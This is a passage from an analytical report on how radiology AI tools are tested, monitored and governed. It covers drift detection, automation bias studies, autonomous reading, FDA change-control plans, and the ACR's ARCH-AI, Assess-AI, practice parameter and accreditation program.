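The statement is inconsistent about what hospitals must do each year. Its key statements call for a yearly re-evaluation of the performance of every model in clinical use, but its take-home points call only for yearly "re-evaluation of the need to assess model performance". A hospital with twenty tools would need twenty labeled test sets to follow the first instruction, but could follow the second by discussing whether any of the tools need testing. The stricter version is safer, but many departments probably lack the resources for it. A sensible compromise would be to run yearly tests on the tools whose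 errors are dangerous or hard to notice, and to record the reason for skipping any of the others.

### Watching scanners, protocols and patients

A hospital can also monitor the tool's inputs. When it accepts the tool, it records a baseline of its scanner manufacturers, MRI field strengths, CT detectors, imaging protocols and patient demographics. Software then compares later examinations with that baseline, largely by reading the metadata in the image files. A large enough change triggers a re-evaluation.

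This method needs no ground truth and can raise an alarm on the day of the change, but it only catches changes in recorded items. The 2024 statement names software updates as a cause of declining accuracy but does not include the scanner's software version among the items to track, although that entry in the image files explained the jump in Aberdeen.

A change in the images also doesn't prove that the AI has become less accurate. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, looked for unusual images directly, and most of those it found had real quality problems such as poor positioning. It also kept a running total of small deviations in the AI's outputs, with an alarm set to go off if the total passed a limit. The outputs stayed stable for most findings. The 2024 statement says that drift "will cause" performance to degrade, which is too strong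 as a general rule.

Tracking outputs would easily have caught the jump in Aberdeen, where the recall rate more than doubled, but smaller shifts are harder to see. Kelly and colleagues found so much week-to-week variation that they expected drift to be difficult to detect in a screening population, where cancer is rare.

### Comparison with radiologists' reports

Continuous monitoring compares the tool's output with the radiologist's final report. Software extracts the finding from the report and stores the comparison along with details of the scanner, protocol, radiation dose and patient. The results can go into a multi-hospital registry, such as the ACR's Assess-AI. A rise in disagreements triggers an investigation. The hospital should decide beforehand whom to notify and how the department will work while the tool is being investigated.

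The 2024 statement gives the hypothetical example of a tool that detects brain hemorrhages on CT. A hospital with several scanners notices that the tool's performance has declined. The hospital's registry data show that the decline comes from a single scanner and began after a software upgrade or a change of protocol on that machine. Without the breakdown by scanner, the hospital might have missed the problem. If the tool's sensitivity is 90% on five equally busy scanners and drops to 60% on one of them, the overall figure falls only to 84%.

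The statement also recommends that hospitals track examinations that the tool never processed. A failed transfer can prevent an urgent alert without producing a wrong result that someone could notice.

Continuous monitoring does not suit every tool. Some tools measure things that radiologists don't routinely measure, and a prediction of future disease may take years to check. According to the statement, most institutions could not afford to build a continuous monitoring system themselves. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that they found few practical reports on monitoring.

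The radiologist's report is also a poor ground truth when the tool has influenced it. If the AI makes errors on 50 of 1,000 examinations and radiologists accept half of them, the monitoring system counts the 25 accepted errors as agreement and reports an error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. The reported rate can even fall while the tool gets worse. If errors rise to 80 but radiologists have grown more trusting and accept 70% of them, the system detects only 24 errors and reports a rate of 2.4%.

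The 2024 statement mentions that these labels may be weaker than those from the original validation, but it doesn't discuss this feedback. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking a radiologist to read a random sample without seeing the AI's output, or by checking the tool against biopsies and later scans.

Other AI models can also check a tool's outputs. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used a group of models to rate how far to trust each output of a brain-hemorrhage detection tool, and tested the method on 2,919 studies. The method doesn't require access to the commercial product's internals or have to wait for a report. It is likely to be weakest on cases where all the models make the same mistake.

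### How radiologists respond to wrong output

The 2024 statement says that users "typically" identify a model's failures before they finalize the report. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this cannot be assumed.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

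| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not carry over directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital would accept, which may have made the readers more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is nearly always right.

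In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared each reader's results with and without a real commercial AI tool. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases unaided, then again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second. The AI's false alarms did not mislead them in the same way, as specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly flagged.

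The researchers deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is not an estimate for routine screening. Still, the result suggests that, at least for experienced readers, a cancer the tool fails to mark is more dangerous than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the team wants vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers without adding prompts, because more prompts meant longer reading times.

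Less experienced readers may be vulnerable to false alarms as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). When the AI marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3%. The rate for very experienced readers did not change.

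Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, may help radiologists reject its wrong suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When a wrong suggestion appeared before they had made up their minds, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. But they always used the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Pesapane also warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

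Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. This is sensible, but his experiment suggests it offers limited protection. Readers who saw the wrong suggestion only after an initial reading still revised their answer toward it in 33.9% of cases.

AI support can still improve radiologists' overall performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists reading a set of 150 mammograms distinguished cancers from normal cases better with AI support than without it.

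Radiologists may also trust AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, a commercial tool served as a third reader beside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. A monitoring system that relies on reports would count some of the AI's correct but rejected alarms as errors. Counting disagreements therefore doesn't measure the tool's accuracy unless someone also checks who was right.

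### Conditions for autonomous AI

The examples so far concern augmentative AI, whose output a radiologist reviews before it affects care. Autonomous AI makes a diagnostic decision without direct human oversight. The 2024 statement recommends that regulators distinguish between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems. It calls for additional evidence for more autonomous tools, including a longer record of real-world use. The authors expect most diagnostic decisions to need human supervision "for some time".

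The 2024 statement recommends that hospitals monitor autonomous AI continuously. Staff should be able to see what the tool has done, recognize its typical failures and switch it off quickly. The statement also suggests checking whether each new image resembles the training data, because a fault shows up in accuracy figures only after enough patients have received wrong results.

The statement describes comprehensive continuous monitoring as "not yet mature" but requires it before any autonomous tool goes into use, so few hospitals could have met its conditions in 2024. Autonomous use also removes the radiologist's report, with which the AI's results are usually compared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on British practice, makes this point and proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

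Such samples have to be large. If the AI misses a serious finding in 2 of every 1,000 X-rays it calls normal, a random sample of 500 of those X-rays will contain one miss on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

A hospital's ability to switch the tool off also depends on staffing. If it has cut its radiologists' hours because the AI reads the normal X-rays, switching the AI off leaves nobody to read them. The statement's requirement for a quick way to disable the tool should therefore include a plan for who takes over the reading.

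### Using it where radiologists are scarce

The case for autonomous AI is strongest where patients would otherwise wait weeks for a reading or never get one. The fair comparison there is with the care patients actually receive, so a tool that a London hospital would reject might still save lives. Some evidence suggests that AI can read images well on its own. Kelly and colleagues found, in the part of their study that used older mammograms, that the AI identified 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

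However, the 2019 statement had already warned about places with no local radiologist to veto a result. Such places also have nobody to supply the ground truth for monitoring. The 2024 statement warns that automated decisions could lack human judgment, and that even augmentative AI might divert money from training and keeping specialists. A British evaluation was also less encouraging than Kelly's. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports that radiologists flagged eight breast cancers that the AI missed, while the AI found none that the radiologists missed.

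The statement calls for a balance between access and quality but does not explain how to strike it. In regions with some general radiologists, augmentative AI seems the better first step. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which augmentative AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection toward that of breast specialists. In regions without general radiologists, a hospital could start by using AI for one narrow task and send a random sample of images to radiologists elsewhere to review.

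### Current authorization

Oxipit's ChestLink was the first autonomous AI for reading chest X-rays in the EU. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes its 2022 clearance to work without a radiologist's oversight. It issues reports only on X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists read the rest. Certificates can lapse or change, so a hospital should ask for the current one before relying on that clearance.

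In the United States, the FDA authorized an autonomous tool for diabetic eye disease in 2018, but it analyzes retinal photographs, which are outside radiology. It is unclear whether the agency has authorized any radiology tool to issue a diagnosis that no physician checks. The best-known new products still require a physician's approval. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes First Read, which drafts the text of a report for the radiologist to approve. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) noted in June that the FDA had not authorized this or similar drafting tools, although some practices were already using them in research studies.

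### Planned changes to a model

The 2024 statement described FDA draft guidance that would let companies change an AI tool after approval under a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA finalized the guidance in December 2024. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, the final text largely followed the April 2023 draft. The current version dates from August 2025.

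Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it plans to make to a device, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

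Companies are already using these plans. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports that qXR-Detect has one, which allows Qure.ai to update the algorithm without further clearance. This makes the statement's advice to retest each new version more important, because a tool can now change without a new FDA clearance to alert the hospital. Purchase contracts should require the vendor to announce every update before installing it.

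## How the recommendations entered training, standards and accreditation

Neither statement was binding, so their influence depends on what later documents took from them. A citation is the best evidence of this. Shared authors make influence plausible, but they may have drawn on the same earlier ideas for both texts. Similar content is weak evidence on its own, because radiologists were already publishing advice on testing and monitoring AI before 2024.

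*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* makes the clearest use of the 2019 statement, quoting its rule on financial gain. This is partly self-citation, since Adrian Brady, Elmar Kotter and An Tang signed both statements. The later documents also share many authors with the two statements but rarely cite either one.

### The 2025 syllabus

In October 2025 the AAPM, ACR, RSNA and SIIM published *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline et al., 2025), a list of what people who work with imaging AI should know. It is written for four audiences: users, purchasers, physicians who help to develop tools, and developers. Kitamura, Kline and colleagues call it a syllabus rather than a curriculum because it lists competencies and leaves the teaching method open.

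Users should learn that AI fails in ways a human would not, and that automation bias makes those failures harder to catch. They should know which use the FDA cleared a tool for and whom to call if it suddenly gets worse. Purchasers should count staff support, upgrades and monitoring as part of the cost, and check whether the vendor tested the tool on patients like their own. They should also know that a tool can benefit patients and still lose money for the hospital.

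Physicians who work with developers help choose the clinical problem, define the labels and explain which errors would harm patients. Developers need to understand hospital workflows, medical image formats, privacy law and FDA requirements.

Ten of the 31 authors had signed one of the two statements, including Raymond Geis, the 2019 statement's lead author. The reference list includes neither statement. Much of the advice to purchasers resembles the 2024 statement, but at least one part has an older source. Kitamura and colleagues support their advice on governance committees with a 2022 article whose authors include Nina Kottler and Bibb Allen, who later co-wrote the 2024 statement.

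The syllabus covers little of the ethics in the 2019 statement. Its main text includes bias and privacy law but not patients' consent, ownership of scans, exclusive data contracts or the argument about who may profit from patients' data.

The RSNA now offers some of the teaching that the syllabus did not provide. Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026) describes an on-demand course in evaluating, implementing and using imaging AI.

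### ARCH-AI and Assess-AI

The ACR turned similar advice into two programs for hospitals. The first, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), began in June 2024, five months after the 2024 statement. A facility earns the designation by attesting that it meets the criteria in the American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information*:

- a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead
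- an inventory of the AI models in use
- a cybersecurity or compliance check before deployment
- a documented process for testing models on local data
- documented training for users
- a mechanism for monitoring models, and registration for the ACR's registry, Assess-AI

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that each organization can adapt them. This makes the designation easier to earn but less informative. A patient who sees the badge learns that the hospital says it has a testing process, but not how well its tools performed.

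Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced at the RSNA's 2024 meeting, collects data on how AI tools perform in practice. A hospital sends it de-identified AI outputs, radiology reports and details of each examination. A large language model extracts from each report whether the radiologist described the finding. The registry calculates concordance, the share of examinations on which the radiologist and the AI agree, and compares it with other sites' figures. Staff can open the images from discordant cases on their own system to check whether the radiologist or the AI was right. In May 2026 the ACR listed twelve uses that the registry covers, including brain hemorrhage, collapsed lung and bone age.

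The registry improves on the 2024 statement in one respect, because hospitals can sort results by the scanner's software version, which the statement left off its list of things to track. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers concordance for one tool.

However, concordance also rises when radiologists accept more of a tool's mistakes. Comparing results with other hospitals does not solve this, because their radiologists may have the same habit. Tessa Cook, a University of Pennsylvania radiologist who co-wrote the 2019 statement, said in June 2026 that the ACR was working on better reference standards using electronic health records. These standards could provide a check that does not depend on the radiologist's report.

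Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported 22 health systems with 965 facilities in ARCH-AI, when only four systems were fully live in the Assess-AI registry. AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report on Cook's June talk, gives later registry figures of 26 systems and 171 facilities. The ARCH-AI and Assess-AI counts come from different dates, but they suggest that many facilities with the ARCH-AI designation were not yet sending data to the registry. The American College of Radiology named the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, as the first ARCH-AI participant outside the United States.

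It is hard to credit the 2024 statement with either program. It mentions Assess-AI as an example of a registry, so its ACR authors were partly describing something their organization was already building. Allen was also chief medical officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute, and he spoke for the ACR when it launched ARCH-AI (American College of Radiology, 2024). Coombs and colleagues cite neither statement, but they cite a 2021 article by Allen and others on testing and monitoring AI, subtitled "Try It, Buy It, Check It".

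### The 2026 practice parameter

In May 2026 the Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the first practice parameter on imaging AI, which the ACR had written with SIIM. Practice parameters are policy documents in which the ACR describes good practice. According to the ACR, the Council approved 29 practice parameters and technical standards at that meeting, including this one, and only four of them were new. SIIM (2026) called the AI parameter the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI in clinical workflows.

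The American College of Radiology's Council voted on Resolution 13, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the resolution, each practice should set up a governance group that includes a physician who interprets images and can lead the group. The group decides which tools to test, deploy and retire, and keeps minutes of the risks it accepts. Vendors stay out of discussions about their own products, and a physician who requests a tool takes no part in the decision. The practice also keeps an inventory listing each tool's version, intended use, test results and any FDA-authorized plan for changing it.

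The practice agrees on the performance it expects before local acceptance testing, then runs the tool on local images from a variety of scanners and protocols. Setting targets in advance removes some of the selection bias in the 2024 statement's "WOW" cases. Users need documented training, with further training after each new version.

Monitoring should be continuous, with periodic reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and results for different groups of patients. If a tool is well calibrated, findings it rates as 80% likely are present about 80% of the time. The practice should also log how often physicians accept or override the AI, and decide who has the authority to take it offline.

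| | 2024 statement | 2026 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | "Ideal" in one passage, "essential" in another | Every practice should have a process for it |
| Performance targets | No passing score | Each practice sets its own before testing |
| After a software update | Repeat the local validation | Retrain users; no explicit call to repeat the test |
| Monitoring | Continuous for autonomous tools, periodic tests for some others | Continuous, with periodic reports |
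| Yearly minimum | Yes, but two passages differ on what it requires | None |
| Autonomous AI | Acceptable under strict conditions | A physician should review output before anyone communicates or stores it |
| Telling patients | Patients should know when AI is in use | Encouraged |

The lack of a yearly minimum hardly matters for a tool that a registry covers, because continuous data should show a decline in performance sooner than a yearly test would. It matters more for tools whose output radiologists don't normally report, because a practice that cannot monitor them continuously now has no deadline for checking them another way.

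The resolution would also largely exclude autonomous AI. It recommends that only a "qualified end-user" use an AI tool, defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the tool. The 2024 statement had set conditions under which a hospital might use AI without such a physician.

The resolution and the 2019 statement differ on liability. Geis and colleagues wanted developers to bear more of the responsibility for software that cleans up low-dose CT scans. The resolution does not cover AI that reconstructs images, except to ask medical physicists to consider its effect on other tools. For the tools it does cover, it holds that practices and their physicians ultimately bear responsibility and liability, though a court could decide otherwise.

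#### Generative AI and other unregulated tools

The resolution recommends extra oversight for tools that the FDA does not regulate, such as software a hospital writes for its own use and generative AI, which produces new text or images. A practice that uses these tools may need a review by its institutional review board (the committee that oversees research on people), a legal review and more resources for monitoring.

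This is little guidance for a tool that drafts a whole report. A fracture detector can only miss a fracture or flag one that isn't there, but a drafted report can omit a tumor, invent one, put it in the wrong lung or recommend the wrong follow-up. Targets for such a tool would have to distinguish these errors by their danger to the patient, and the resolution does not explain how. *Establishing a Multi-Society Generative AI Task Force Within Radiology* (Hsiao, Treat and Javan, 2024) had proposed that six societies, including the American College of Radiology (ACR), ESR, RSNA and SIIM, work on generative AI together. In July 2026 the ACR reported that it was developing an automated way to assess report-drafting models in Assess-AI.

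#### Where the requirements came from

The resolution's thirteen references include neither statement, though the resolution and the statements share some authors. Cook chaired the writing committee, and Kottler, a 2024 author, represented SIIM on it. Christoph Wald, another 2024 author, chaired the ACR's informatics commission, and David Larson, who led the Stanford framework on data sharing, chaired the ACR's commission on quality and safety.

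ARCH-AI is the better-documented source. Coombs and colleagues write that lessons from it informed the practice parameter, and Cook was in a position to know. A preview copy from the American College of Radiology, probably an earlier draft, supports this, as it has almost the same requirement as ARCH-AI for local experts to test models on local data. The preview copy was more lenient than the resolution. It called for monitoring but did not specify that it be continuous, and it had no rules for stopping a tool. The 2024 statement may well have shaped these changes through the people who wrote it, but the documents do not show this.

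#### The legal disclaimer

According to its preamble, the practice parameter is an educational tool, not a set of inflexible rules, and nobody should use it to establish a legal standard of care. A physician may reasonably depart from it, but should consider recording the reason if the departure is substantial.

Courts can disagree. A footnote cites an Iowa case in which the state's supreme court refused to treat an ACR technical standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. It also cites a concurring opinion from Arizona that called specialty societies' guidelines useful in determining the standard of care. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, tell hospital administrators that thorough records show that an organization "exercised reasonable care". This suggests that missing records may help a patient who sues the hospital.

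### Accreditation

On December 1, 2026, the ACR announced an accreditation program for facilities that use imaging AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the program will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. It builds on the practice parameter and will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and monitoring. It will also cover some tools that the FDA does not regulate as medical devices.

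The announcement seems to conflict with earlier reports. *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* (Radiology Business, March 2025) reported that the ACR hoped to start the program in about 2027 if its Council approved. *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* (Becker's Hospital Review) said approval was expected in spring 2027. A pilot would come first, in early 2027.

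The likely explanation is that the Council votes twice, first on developing AI accreditation, which probably covers the pilot, and later on the full program. Cook wrote in a column for ACR members that in May 2026 the Council approved the "exploration and development" of AI accreditation. In June, she said that the ACR would still seek the Council's approval as it developed the process further. According to Imaging Technology News' *American College of Radiology Announces Gold Medalists, Honorary Fellows for '27* (2026), the ACR's next annual meeting runs from May 1 to 5, 2027, which fits the earlier forecast. No facility has yet earned the accreditation.

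Accreditation should be a stronger check than ARCH-AI, which the ACR expects to retire once the new program is established. The 2025 plan called for qualified peer reviewers, so someone outside the facility would examine its evidence. Much will depend on how strict the reviewers are, because requiring each practice to set its own targets achieves little if reviewers accept any target.

### The burden on small practices

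A large hospital already employs the physicists, data scientists, IT staff and lawyers whom the practice parameter describes, but a rural practice with three radiologists does not. The resolution partly addresses this gap by allowing one person to fill several roles and a practice to rely on its vendor or a regional partner. The ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, told Radiology Business that the college had built Assess-AI on its existing accreditation infrastructure so that small and rural practices would have the same access as large ones.

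Shared software reduces the cost of monitoring, but a practice that sees only 50 fractures a year still can't measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. Separate figures for women, children or one scanner would be even less certain. National data can show whether a tool works well on average, but a small practice may still be unable to tell whether it works well locally. The ACR could help by publishing results from groups of small practices with similar scanners and patients.

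### Radiologists writing the rules

The 2019 statement admitted that radiologists also have an interest in rules that keep AI under their control. The clearest example is the definition of a qualified end-user. The preview copy referred to a "licensed practitioner" who could interpret the images unaided, and the resolution narrowed this to a licensed physician. The resolution cites the ACR's draft model legislation on the same term, so the college has also considered putting a definition into law.

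Cook argues in her column that an expert should stay in charge because AI is probabilistic and its behavior can vary in subtle and unpredictable ways, so someone has to assess its output critically. The experiments on automation bias support her in part, since the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But even they often followed the AI, so restricting who may use a tool does not by itself ensure that its output is checked reliably. The definition also does not help places that have no such physician, where the case for autonomous AI is strongest.

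The resolution's conflict-of-interest rules apply to vendors and to physicians who request a tool, but not to radiologists' shared interest in keeping their work. Members from outside the profession could help, but the roles the resolution lists for the governance group do not include a patient. The 2019 statement had two patient advocates among its authors, and the European review *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation* recommends including patient representatives as equal partners. A patient in the group, with no job at stake, might ask whether a rule protects patients or radiologists.
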